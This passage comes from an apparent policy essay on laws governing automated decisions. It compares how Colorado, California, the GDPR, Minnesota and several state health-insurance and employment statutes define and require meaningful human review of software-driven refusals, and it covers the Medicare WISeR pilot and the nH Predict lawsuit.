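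But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. The employer knows how its recruiter worked and can keep records, while the rejected applicant knows neither the score nor who looked at it. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking. Automation bias would also lead recruiters to agree with scores they have seen, so it is reasonable to ask the employer to explain that agreement.

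The Chamber also argues that the presumption conflicts with the act, which requires an output to affect the outcome, not merely match it. This argument is weakened by the fact that the presumption can be rebutted and the legislature expressly allowed presumptions.

The Chamber would replace the consistency condition with factors such as the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent review. Those factors are close to California's definition of human involvement, so the change would largely remove what makes Colorado's test different. The consistency condition can also err in the other direction, by missing decisions that the output influenced. For example, a manager who would have offered ordinary terms might see a recommendation to refuse and compromise by requiring a double deposit. The recommendation changed the decision even though the two don't match. The act could still apply,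 but the attorney general would have to prove the influence without the presumption.

The Chamber also wants the department to confirm that tools applying fixed cut-offs chosen by people are not covered at all, because they exercise no discretion. The August draft had covered a system that refused a homebuyer a grant because her income was above a $75,000 limit, even though an employee reviewed the result. There is nothing to decide if the income figure is right, but a homebuyer refused because the software has the wrong figure needs the act's protection as much as anyone refused by a more complicated system.

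The department had published no final rules by early November 2026. The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and individual rights by January 1, 2027, but clarifying "materially influence" is optional. The statutory test applies from that date with or without the presumption.

### A recruiter and 500 applicants

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks 500 applicants for a job. A recruiter reads the top 50 applications and picks ten people to interview, and everyone else is rejected.

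Applicant 300 is the easy case because nobody opened her file. Under California's test, the employer used the output to deny her an opportunity without human involvement. The recruiter did not review her file by choosing to stop at 50, though the employer might argue that this choice was human involvement. Under Colorado's test, the ranking was more than a minor factor and settled the outcome. Under Article 22, the refusal was based solely on automated processing.

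Applicant 40 reached the recruiter, so whether her rejection counts as an automated decision depends on what the recruiter did. If the recruiter saw only the scores and confirmed the top ten, it still counts under all three tests. The tests begin to give different results when the recruiter reads her application properly and is free to choose her.

| What the recruiter does | California | Colorado, with the October draft | Article 22 |
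|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves applicant 300's file unopened | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Sees only the scores of the top 50 and confirms the top ten | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Reads the top 50 files with the ranks showing, and refuses applicant 40 | Outside | Presumed inside, but the employer can rebut | Outside, unless the recruiter relies heavily on the rank |
| Reads all 500 files with the ranks showing, and refuses applicant 300 | Outside | Presumed inside, but the employer can rebut | Outside, unless the recruiter relies heavily on the rank |
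| Records a decision on all 500 before seeing any rank, and keeps to it | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Under California's rules, the decision about applicant 40 no longer counts as automated if the recruiter analyzes the rest of her file and has authority to depart from the ranking. It is still automated if company policy requires interviews in rank order, because the recruiter then has no authority to change that order.

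Colorado's answer depends more on when the recruiter saw the rank and whether the result matched it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a law firm's commentary on the August draft, concludes that a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top would trigger the presumption. The employer could rebut it for applicant 40 with notes showing that the recruiter examined her experience and rejected her for reasons unrelated to the rank. If the recruiter rejects applicant 3 despite her high rank, the presumption does not arise, and the employer has a good argument that the output did not cause the rejection.

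Article 22 of the GDPR is hard to apply to a recruiter who reads every file but nearly always follows the vendor's ranking. After SCHUFA, the ranking itself may count as the decision. But frequent agreement could mean either that the recruiter relies heavily on the ranking or that the recruiter independently reaches the same sound conclusions, so European courts face the same problem of proof that the Chamber raises in Colorado.

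A small change in design can alter these results. Suppose the software hides the ranks and gives the recruiter 50 files in alphabetical order. All three laws still cover Applicant 300. Probably none of them now covers Applicant 40, because the software only passed her file to the recruiter, who rejected it without seeing a score.

If the software summarizes the applications instead of ranking them, California's rules may cover more than Colorado's. Colorado excludes tools that people use solely to summarize or organize information for human review. A recruiter who reads 500 summaries and no applications has reviewed the software's output but perhaps no other relevant information, which would not count as human involvement on a literal reading of California's rules. Colorado's exclusion does not cover a system whose inferences materially influence the decision, however, and the August notice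 defined an inference to include any opinion or characterization. "Five years in retail" would be a summary, but "lacks ambition" would be an inference. Language models can easily go from summarizing to making inferences, and an employer may not notice.

### How each test rewards nominal review

If courts took "solely" literally, it would encourage nominal review most, because any human approval would be enough to avoid the rule. European regulators already discount approval without real scrutiny, and the SCHUFA ruling makes such approval even less useful to a lender that relies heavily on someone else's score. The ruling also gives credit bureaus a reason to care how lenders use their scores. A bureau might forbid lenders by contract to rely heavily on its scores, but this would help applicants only if the bureau checked that lenders complied.

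Under California's definition of human involvement, merely clicking to approve a decision does not count. But a company that meets the definition avoids all the duties that come with automated decisions, including notice, so it has a strong incentive to appear to meet it. The company can easily document that the reviewer had training and authority, but whether the reviewer analyzed anything is much harder to show, and the definition does not specify how much analysis is enough. Reviewing 500 applications would take 25 hours at three minutes each and about 42 minutes at five seconds each. Both reviews could produce a record that a qualified person had opened every file. Only the 25-hour review plausibly meets the definition, and someone would have to check the timestamps to tell the two apart.

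On the act's wording alone, Colorado gives companies the least reason to add a nominal reviewer, because an output can still influence a decision that a person reviews. Two of the August draft's examples, a scholarship award and a promotion decision, involve covered systems even though people reviewed the results. The looser standard restores some of that incentive. Byte Back expected the standard to make it easier for companies to argue that a technology falls outside the act, and under the October draft, evidence of independent review can defeat the presumption. A company could respond by having its recruiters review applications independently, or by just giving them a form with a box marked "independent review". Kara Williams of EPIC, a privacy group, testified at the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility.

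The Chamber's best argument is that companies have less reason to pay for careful human review if it doesn't exempt them from the law. An exemption encourages both genuine and sham review, and removing it takes away the incentive for both. The better choice depends on how well regulators can tell the two apart and on how often even conscientious reviewers correct the software, which needs to be tested in experiments. The October draft is meant to reward only genuine review, based on evidence from the time of the decision. The most convincing evidence of this kind is a judgment that the recruiter recorded before seeing the score, because nobody can produce it by clicking "confirm" afterwards.

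A practical weakness of all these tests is that the company applies them to itself first. If a California employer decides that its recruiter is involved enough to take a decision outside the rules, the applicant gets no notice under those rules that software ranked her, and she has no reason to suspect that the employer might be wrong. New York City's hiring-tool law leaves employers similar discretion.

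## What a person can demand before and after a decision

Suppose a woman in Denver applies in January 2027 for a job that requires twelve months of relevant experience. She has fourteen, but the employer's software finds only four in her application and ranks her low, and she gets no interview. If Colorado's act covers the decision, the employer must notify her before it uses the software and explain the refusal afterwards. She can then correct the error and may be able to have a person reconsider her application.

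The act describes these rights briefly and leaves much of the detail to the attorney general's rules, which are due by January 1. The act does not make its start date conditional on those rules, although the law firm Davis Polk describes it that way. If the rules were late, the applicant would still have her statutory rights, but with less guidance on what they mean.

### Notice before the software runs

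The employer must give "clear and conspicuous" notice that it uses the technology for such decisions and tell people how to learn more. A prominent public notice is enough, such as a link beside the application's submit button. The employer does not have to describe what the software measures or how much the result counts.

The applicant cannot ask the employer to assess her without the software, so she can avoid it only by not applying. The notice may be more useful to unions, journalists and officials, who can learn from it which employers use such systems.

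### An account within 30 days

Within 30 days of the decision, the employer must describe it in plain language and explain what part the software played. It must also explain her other rights and give her a simple way to learn the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The employer has to provide these details only to the extent that the developer has supplied them. It may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so.

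Under a narrow reading, an employer could send a letter explaining only that software ranked the applicants using employment information. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the rules, objects in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that an applicant cannot tell from such a category what to investigate. If the employer instead tells her that it counted four months of experience and required twelve, she can see the mistake at once.

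The Colorado Department of Law's August draft goes further and requires the principal reasons "with specificity". An employer could not just cite its internal standards. It would have to disclose a score that was a principal reason for the refusal, explain any inference it relied on, and identify any fact that led to automatic denial. A company that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would violate the act.

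Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, argues that the act requires only a plain-language description. He calls the draft an explainability mandate that would in effect ban any system that cannot produce reasons for individual decisions. The text gives him some support, because Colorado's 2024 act expressly required companies to disclose principal reasons and the legislature left those words out of the replacement. But the legislature also told the attorney general to make sure people receive "meaningful and understandable information", and it is hard to explain the software's part in a refusal without explaining why it ranked the person low.

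Under federal credit law, a rejected loan applicant usually already gets a notice with reasons, and the August draft lets the lender add the Colorado information to it. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, asks the state to accept the federal notice unchanged in its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026). But under the act, a federal notice is enough only if it also meets Colorado's requirements.

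Businesses also object to naming their data sources. The interim draft of October 6 requires a deployer to name each data broker, court, school or employer that supplied data, and presumes that the deployer knows where its vendor got the information. Crenshaw replies that tracing every source may be impossible and that categories such as "public records" should be enough. The presumption seems harsh on a small employer that bought a finished product. But an applicant whose background report contains someone else's conviction needs to know which company holds the incorrect record, because otherwise the next employer may get the same report.

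### Correcting facts but not scores

The applicant can ask for instructions on obtaining her data and correcting anything "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate". She has this right even though Colorado's general privacy law excludes job applicants. The act does not require a company to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

So she can have the four months changed to fourteen, but she cannot demand that the employer change her reliability score of 31 out of 100 just because she considers herself reliable. Some limit like this is probably necessary, since nobody can look up a person's true reliability. Correction doesn't help her if every input is right but the score is wrong because the model gives some fact too much weight. In that case, she needs the human review.

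Both drafts would at least let her see the score. The Chamber wants companies to disclose only the categories of data behind it, because people could use published scores to infer how a fraud or credit model works. This worry is reasonable for fraud models, though the act already protects legally required fraud-prevention programs. It is much less persuasive for a ranking of job applicants, who under the Chamber's proposal would be contesting a number they had never seen.

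The August draft also covers disputes over facts. If the employer got a fact from someone else and has no documents to support it, the applicant's word that it is wrong is enough. After a correction, she can have the employer repeat the decision with the right data. The act itself is narrower. It grants "meaningful human review and reconsideration" together, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so an employer might argue that it must correct her file but need not reopen the job.

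### What counts as meaningful human review

The Colorado General Assembly defined meaningful human review by who the reviewer is and what the reviewer does. The August draft specifies some details that the definition leaves open.

| What the act requires of the reviewer | What it leaves open | What the August draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to approve, modify or override the decision | Whether people may review their own decisions | Where feasible, the reviewer neither made the decision nor reports to the person who did, and managers may not steer or punish the reviewer |
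| Considers relevant, available primary evidence | How far to look beyond the file | The reviewer knows the subject well enough to judge the evidence, and the applicant can send in more |
| Has training for the review | How much training, and in what | Training covers accuracy and objectivity, the system's inputs and the subject of the decision |
| Does not default to the system's output | How anyone would prove it | No ADMT assists the review, and the reviewer gives reasons specific to the evidence |
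| Has access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, inputs and main factors | Whether the reviewer reads it | The company keeps a record that the reviewer had access |

"Primary evidence" means that a reviewer has to look at something like the application itself. A manager who sees only a score and confirms it within seconds fails this part of the definition and almost certainly defaults to the output too. But the definition applies only to reviews that people request, so whoever made the original decision could have worked the same way.

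The hardest part to prove is that a reviewer defaulted to the software's output, since an honest reviewer will often agree with good software. The August draft therefore requires a record of the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available and a written justification. The times are probably better evidence than the justification, because a language model can write a plausible one in seconds. Thornhill asks for a record of what the reviewer considered, which would show more than a list of what was available.

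The Chamber maintains in both letters that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. That leaves out three of the statute's five requirements: primary evidence, not defaulting to the output, and information about the system. The Chamber's objections to the draft's additions are stronger.

The Chamber points out that a small business may have nobody independent to do the review. SIFMA argues that a reviewer's competence and authority should matter more than separation within the organization. But even competent people defend their own decisions, and the draft requires independence only "whenever feasible". If software alone refused the applicant, the reviewer has no original human decision-maker to be independent of, and the rule puts little burden on the company.

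The Chamber also objects to the ban on ADMT in the review because it expects the ban to make large numbers of reviews slow and expensive. The ban does not cover tools that only summarize or organize information, because the act does not count them as ADMT. A reviewer could still use a language model to organize a 60-page file, but could not ask it whether to reverse the refusal. That distinction seems sensible, though in some fields a second system without access to the first one's answer might catch more errors than a tired employee.

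The Chamber is plainly right to want the rule to make clear that a reviewer's agreement with the software does not by itself show that the review was inadequate. The draft treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, which might suggest that confirming a decision is a sign that it was not. Reviewers would then have a reason to reverse sound decisions. Even with that change, an official could still question a company whose reviewers had confirmed 5,000 refusals in a row.

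### How long a challenge takes

Under the August draft, the employer must acknowledge a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. SIFMA supports these deadlines, while the Chamber wants extensions for cases that involve auditing the system. If the employer takes its full 30 days to explain the refusal and the applicant asks for review the same day, she could wait 75 days from the decision for an answer. If she first requests her data, which can take another 45 days, the wait could reach 120 days, and the employer will probably have hired someone else by then.

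The draft would therefore require companies to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". This works well when a person stands to lose something she already has, such as a lease or a monthly subsidy, because the company can leave it in place. It helps a new applicant much less unless the employer holds the position open. The Chamber objects that suspending credit denials and lease decisions would be disruptive, and SIFMA argues that the act gives the department no power to require suspensions.

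### What "commercially reasonable" may remove

The act grants human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" and does not define the phrase. A company could read it as excusing any review that costs more than the applicant's business is worth. On that reading, people seeking small loans, low-paid jobs or cheap apartments would lose the right first, and companies often automate decisions about these applicants most heavily.

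The August draft would make that reading hard to defend. The company would have to show with specific evidence that review was unreasonable, given the harm to the person, whether that harm is reversible, what the evidence might add, the company's size, and the cost and difficulty of the review. Review would be presumed reasonable if the refusal is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". The company could rebut that presumption by showing that review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

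In one of the department's examples, a property manager declines to renew a low-income tenant's lease because software counted rule violations that an investigation had cleared her of. Housing is a basic need, so the manager must normally have someone consider her evidence. In another example, software rejects a shopper's application for a store credit card at the checkout. The reviewer checks that the software worked and that her credit score was below the limit, but need not look at the underlying evidence. This seems to conflict with the act, which defines review as considering the relevant, available primary evidence. A shopper whose low credit score came from another person's debt would learn only that the software had applied the limit correctly.

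SIFMA wants to go further and let companies refuse review of high-volume decisions, such as rejected job and credit card applications, if the notice clearly states the criteria. It also wants "basic human need" to mean food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to exclude lending. The Chamber wants the rules to make clear that a job is not automatically a basic need. If the rules narrowed the term in these ways, the presumption would help mainly with housing and perhaps with some public benefits, because the act exempts most health care organizations from its review provisions.

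Most people who are refused will probably never ask for a review, so the number of refusals overstates the work of reviewing them. SIFMA's exemption would take the right to a review away from everyone because of work that few of them would create.

That could change, because an applicant can now have an AI assistant write and send the request in a minute. If an employer refuses 10,000 applicants a year and spends 20 minutes on each review, the reviews would take about 67 hours a year if 2 percent of those applicants asked for one, and almost 1,700 if half did. The "commercially reasonable" defense would become more plausible as more people used the right. The department could prepare by letting companies group requests that raise the same fault and answer them with one investigation.

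EPIC and its allies, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, are pressing for stronger rules. In July, EPIC (2026) urged the department to close "some of the loopholes in the legislative text". In October, it called the draft a positive step but was still concerned about evasion. The department can put the burden of proof on companies, as it has proposed, but it cannot remove "commercially reasonable" from the statute.

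Business groups also want more time. SIFMA asks for enforcement to begin on January 1, 2028, and the Chamber asks for at least twelve months after the final rules. The consumer lenders' association AFSA (2026) wants "considerably more time." Their complaint is fair, since companies may see the final rules only weeks before they apply, but it is a better argument for a transition period than for weaker rights.

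### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's rules, which start on the same day, require businesses to disclose more before a decision. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business must tell people, when or before it collects their data for automated decisions, which categories of information affect the output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, and what a human does. It must also describe how it would make the decision for people who opt out. After a decision, a person can ask how the system processed her information, what it produced, and how the business used the result. The rules on automated decisions do not mention correction, but California's general privacy law gives people a separate right to correct their data.

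The business then has to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The business chooses which, so the person may not get the one she prefers. A loan applicant who expects software to misread her irregular income would be better served by an opt-out, because an appeal helps her only after she has been refused. Most businesses will probably choose the appeal, which is usually cheaper. But California has no counterpart to "commercially reasonable", so a business that offers appeals cannot turn one down because of its cost.

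The exceptions for work and education are large. A business need not offer either protection if it uses a tool solely to assess how well applicants would perform, in order to decide whether to hire or admit them, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A similar exception covers tools used solely to allocate work or set pay. These are the right conditions, but the employer is the first to judge whether it meets them, and a rejected applicant has no way to know whether the tool works. If the woman from Denver had applied to a California company using such a tool, she could have learned what it did with her information but could not have demanded that a person reconsider her application.

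### Profiling rights in Minnesota

Many state privacy laws let people opt out of profiling (automated analysis that evaluates or predicts something about a person) when it leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 2025, also lets people question the result. A company must tell the person why the profiling led to the decision and, if feasible, how she could have gotten a different decision and how she could get one in the future. She can review the data, and if the decision rested on inaccurate data, she can have the company correct it and evaluate her again.

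Learning what would have changed a decision is often more useful than a list of reasons. A tenant who learns that paying off a $400 debt would have led to approval knows what to do next. But Minnesota does not require a human to carry out the new evaluation. Its law also excludes people acting as employees or job applicants, so it would not help a rejected job applicant. It excludes much of the data held by financial companies too, so it would probably do little for someone refused a bank loan.

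### What Colorado gave up in 2026

Colorado's 2024 act would have imposed duties that applied whether or not anyone complained. Byte Back describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law with a duty of reasonable care for developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. The duty would have covered algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex or disability. Deployers would also have needed a risk management program and regular impact assessments, which are written examinations of a system's purpose, data, performance and likely harms. Smaller deployers could have avoided some of these duties.

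The replacement drops the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments. It also changes the right to human review. Under the 2024 act, an appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible", unless an appeal was against the person's interests, for example because delay might endanger them. A company could not have refused a feasible review just because it was expensive.

Colorado's new law requires companies to explain individual refusals, but they no longer have to look for discrimination, which usually appears in outcomes for a group. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the law as shifting attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes, which is accurate for individual refusals but not for discrimination.

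Suppose a lender's software refuses 20,000 people a year, 1,000 of them wrongly because it undervalues income from seasonal work. If 3 percent of those 1,000 ask for review and reviewers correct 60 percent of the errors they see, 18 people get a different answer. If a test of the whole system found the fault and the resulting fix prevented even half of these wrongful refusals, it would help 500 people, including people who never read the refusal letter. Individual rights compare even less well if, as Huq expects, wealth and education predict who appeals, because the people the software harms may be the least likely to object.

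Individual rights work better for isolated mistakes. If the software has confused 40 of the 20,000 with people who share their names, the mistakes would barely show up in an audit of overall error rates, but each of the 40 would recognize the mistake as soon as the lender showed them the record. An applicant cannot find racial bias this way, because she sees only her own score.

The case for dropping the 2024 duties is that companies would have assessed themselves, and many might have produced long documents that changed nothing. The act never took effect, so nobody can know whether that would have happened. Under the new law, developers must still document their systems' known limitations and give instructions for monitoring them, and both developers and deployers can still be liable under existing discrimination law. A company that expects to lose a discrimination case has a reason to test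 its software. But it also has a reason to avoid testing, because the results could give a plaintiff evidence of bias, and a duty to test would have removed that option.

The 2026 act could have kept both kinds of protection, since neither makes the other redundant. The department could use the reviews to recover a little of what the legislature gave up. The August draft requires a company to record whether each reviewer approved, modified or overrode the software's output. The company would therefore already have the data to work out how often its software was wrong and in what kinds of cases, but the draft does not require anyone to do so.

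## Decisions that only a human may make

Unlike Colorado's right to review, a law that reserves a decision to a human protects people even if they never ask for a review. States have passed such laws most often in health insurance. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview by the health policy organization KFF, cites a survey in which 84 percent of 93 insurers in 16 states used AI or machine learning for tasks that included reviewing requests for care.

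### A request for care in California

Suppose a woman in Fresno is in a rehabilitation hospital after a stroke, and her doctor asks her health plan to pay for 14 more days. The plan has to decide whether they are medically necessary. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has governed such decisions since January 1, 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

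The plan's software can assess the request first. *California SB 1120* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, requires the software to use her medical history, the circumstances her doctor describes and anything else relevant in her record. The software may not rely solely on group data, such as the average stay of other stroke patients. Regulators can inspect the software, and the plan must periodically review its results.

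The act lets plan staff approve requests without a doctor, and its ban on software covers only decisions to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, but it refers back to a provision about denials and modifications, so software can probably approve the 14 days.

If the software does not approve the care a patient's doctor recommends, a licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues must decide. That person has to consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The health plan has five business days to decide after it receives the information it needs, or 72 hours if waiting would seriously endanger the patient.

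If the plan refuses care, it must explain the clinical reasons and the criteria it used. It must also give her doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so somebody has to answer for the decision. Because she is already in the hospital, the plan cannot cut off her care until it has notified her doctor and the doctor has agreed to a care plan.

The act does not forbid software from recommending a refusal. For example, a reviewer may open the file and find a note that similar patients usually leave after nine days. The reviewer must still "review and consider" the evidence, but the act sets no minimum time. The word "delay" is also hard to apply, because software that holds a request for a doctor has arguably delayed it, yet the act requires a doctor for every refusal. The sensible reading is that the deadlines limit the wait.

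In a California State Senate statement, the bill's author argued that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand a patient's medical history". That reason is getting weaker, because current software can read a whole medical record that a hurried reviewer would only skim. The telephone number is a better reason for the law, because it would still matter if the software were always right.

### How Texas, Arizona and Washington differ

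Seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The laws share the principle that software should not make the final decision to deny coverage, but the wording of the rule varies.

| State | Limit on software | What the human must do | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | May not deny, delay or modify care | Consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her circumstances | January 2025 |
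| Texas | May not make a denial "wholly or partly" | The 2025 act adds nothing | Plans issued or renewed from January 2026 |
| Arizona | None | Review each denial individually, using independent medical judgment | July 2026 |
| Washington | May not deny without human review | The same as in California | June 2026 |

California, Arizona and Washington allow a doctor to read the whole file, see the software's recommendation to deny coverage, and agree with it, but Texas might not. The bill the Texas Legislature first considered would have barred software only as the "sole basis" of a denial. A much stricter draft of *S.B. No. 815* would have barred insurers from using it even to "suggest" or "recommend" one. The version the legislature passed in 2025 drops those verbs from the ban, which suggests that recommendations are legal. But a recommendation that tipped the doctor's decision could be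 said to have "partly" made it, which the ban covers. A cautious insurer would therefore hide the software's recommendation until the doctor had decided.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) never mentions AI, although legislators started with a bill that expressly prohibited AI denials, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. It requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial and not to "rely solely on recommendations from any other source", which covers recommendations from a junior nurse as well as from an algorithm. This wording avoids arguments about what counts as AI. It may also create a bottleneck, because on a literal reading one director must review every denial. A director who works 2,000 hours a year and faces 20,000 denials would have six minutes for each, even with no other duties.

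The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) passed with no votes against it. Washington insurers must also report the percentage of their denials made with the help of AI, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend* (2026). Data on how often the human reviewers disagreed with the software would be more useful.

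A critic quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* objects that these laws do not make clear how much review is enough, and expects the review to become a formality over time. In the same article, a trade group for nonprofit insurers complains that a patchwork of rules takes time away from patients. That complaint carries less weight because many insurers had already promised in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials.

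KFF notes that most of these laws cover only judgments about medical necessity and may not cover refusals of treatments that the plan excludes. State insurance law also does not apply to many workers' plans.

### Medicare's rule and its pilot

Since January 2024, a federal rule has applied to coverage decisions by Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) explained in a memo that plans must base these decisions on the circumstances of "each specific individual", including medical history, the physician's recommendations and clinical notes. A health care professional must also review any denial based on medical necessity.

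Medicare Advantage plans may still use algorithms to help make coverage decisions. But an algorithm that bases decisions on a larger dataset instead of the patient's own record breaks the rule, according to a summary by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). WHCA's *CMS releases FAQs clarifying 2024 Medicare Advantage final rule* quotes CMS's example of a patient in a nursing facility. Software may predict how long she will stay, but the plan cannot end coverage just because the predicted day has arrived, and must reassess her first.

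KFF described the rule as current in May 2026 and noted that the Trump administration had not finalized a 2024 proposal on bias in the AI these plans use. Minemyer (2026) reported in *CMS issues Medicare Advantage proposals aimed at boosting competition* that the administration proposed further changes to Medicare Advantage in November. Proposals do not change the existing rules until CMS finalizes them.

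Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly, has seldom required approval in advance. The argument for requiring it more often is that paying for each service encourages doctors to order unnecessary ones. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but criticizes the resulting requirements. On January 1, 2026, CMS began a pilot called WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Patients there now need approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine. Technology companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI.

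A human clinician must review every WISeR denial, much as the state laws require. But the clinician works for a company that earns a share of the savings, and Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that the calculation uses requests that "did not result in a paid claim". The company can therefore earn more when it denies a request. Low quality scores reduce its pay, and it loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but the appeal rule does not protect patients who never appeal.

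So far the best-documented problem is delay. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three days. The company accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that had once taken about two weeks to complete. CMS also questioned the Washington contractor's "denial patterns".

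The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to obtain CMS's records. Writing for the group, Cohen (2026) says in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records show widespread delays and denials and reports of patient harm. Hanson cautions that the agency's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. But a rule that reserves only denials for humans does little for a patient who waits eight weeks in pain for an answer, which is a good reason for California's law to cover delay as well.

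WISeR was still running in early December 2026. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a bill to end the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that left WISeR in place expires on December 11. CMS plans to continue the pilot through 2031.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, used a tool called nH Predict that compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care after leaving the hospital. In November 2023, the estates of two members sued in federal court in Minnesota, in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that the company cut off nursing care based on those estimates, overriding the patients' doctors, and disciplined employees who deviated from the estimates. If that is true, humans took part in the decisions but had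 no real authority over them. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and a court does not need to interpret Medicare's rules to check whether the company kept that promise. He dismissed the other state-law claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He also let the families sue even though they had not finished Medicare's appeals process.

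At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling proves none of them. The plaintiffs still have to show that the estimates, rather than a clinician's judgment, ended the coverage, and that the patients were entitled to more care. Their claim that the tool is wrong 90 percent of the time relies on denials that were reversed on appeal, and people who appeal may have unusually strong cases. In May 2026 KFF reported that class actions over algorithmic denials were still pending.

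Even a win for the plaintiffs would protect patients less than a statute does, because the surviving claims depend on what UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents, and an insurer can rewrite those documents.

### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Even a licensed therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. AI can draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, and handle administrative work such as scheduling. The client must agree in writing before AI records or transcribes a session. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

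An insurer's AI-assisted denial is lawful if a clinician approves it, but Illinois bars chatbots from conducting therapy even under supervision. The Illinois act is aimed at services that companies offer as therapy, so it probably does not cover a general chatbot that a lonely person confides in.

Other states have mostly chosen lighter rules. Seven passed laws on consumer chatbots in 2026, many with provisions on users' mental health, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result.

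Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed AB 2575, which dealt with protection for clinicians who override software. He did sign AB 1979, which requires that licensed health workers remain the decision-makers in clinical settings. A nurse in California therefore has the legal authority to disagree with a machine, but the new law does not include the protection that AB 2575 would have given her for doing so. That protection matters a great deal if the allegations about nH Predict are right.

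### Discipline and firing in California

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers, and required them to notify workers about automated systems used in employment decisions generally. Newsom shared the concern about misuse but objected that the restrictions were too broad and that the notice duties would apply to even the most innocuous tools. He also wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's new rules worked first.

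An employer that follows those rules can still let software fire a worker, provided that the worker can appeal to a human afterwards.

The unions tried again with a new bill, SB 947. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that labor leaders told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven, including SB 947, by September 30, 2026. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, which sponsored both versions, said he was "catching up" with public opinion and that health care still needed more human oversight. California statutes normally take effect on the following January 1.

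Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) summarizes the act's terms from press reports. An employer may not fire or discipline a worker solely on the basis of software. An employer that relies "primarily" on software must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation, peer reviews or the personnel file. The employer must also give the worker written notice that AI was the primary basis, a description of the data it used, and the name of a person who can explain more. Notice after a particular firing is much narrower than notice about every tool, which answers part of Newsom's objection.

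An employer can avoid the review by maintaining that the software was a factor but not the primary one. The word "corroborate" is also unfortunate, because a reviewer who sets out to corroborate a firing will look for reasons to agree with it. Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker as slow, and the reviewer finds that her manager also rated her poorly. If the manager took that rating from the same system, it adds no independent evidence. The reviewer should also have to look for evidence in her favor, such as a broken scanner or a medical absence.

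### When to reserve a decision instead of allowing an appeal

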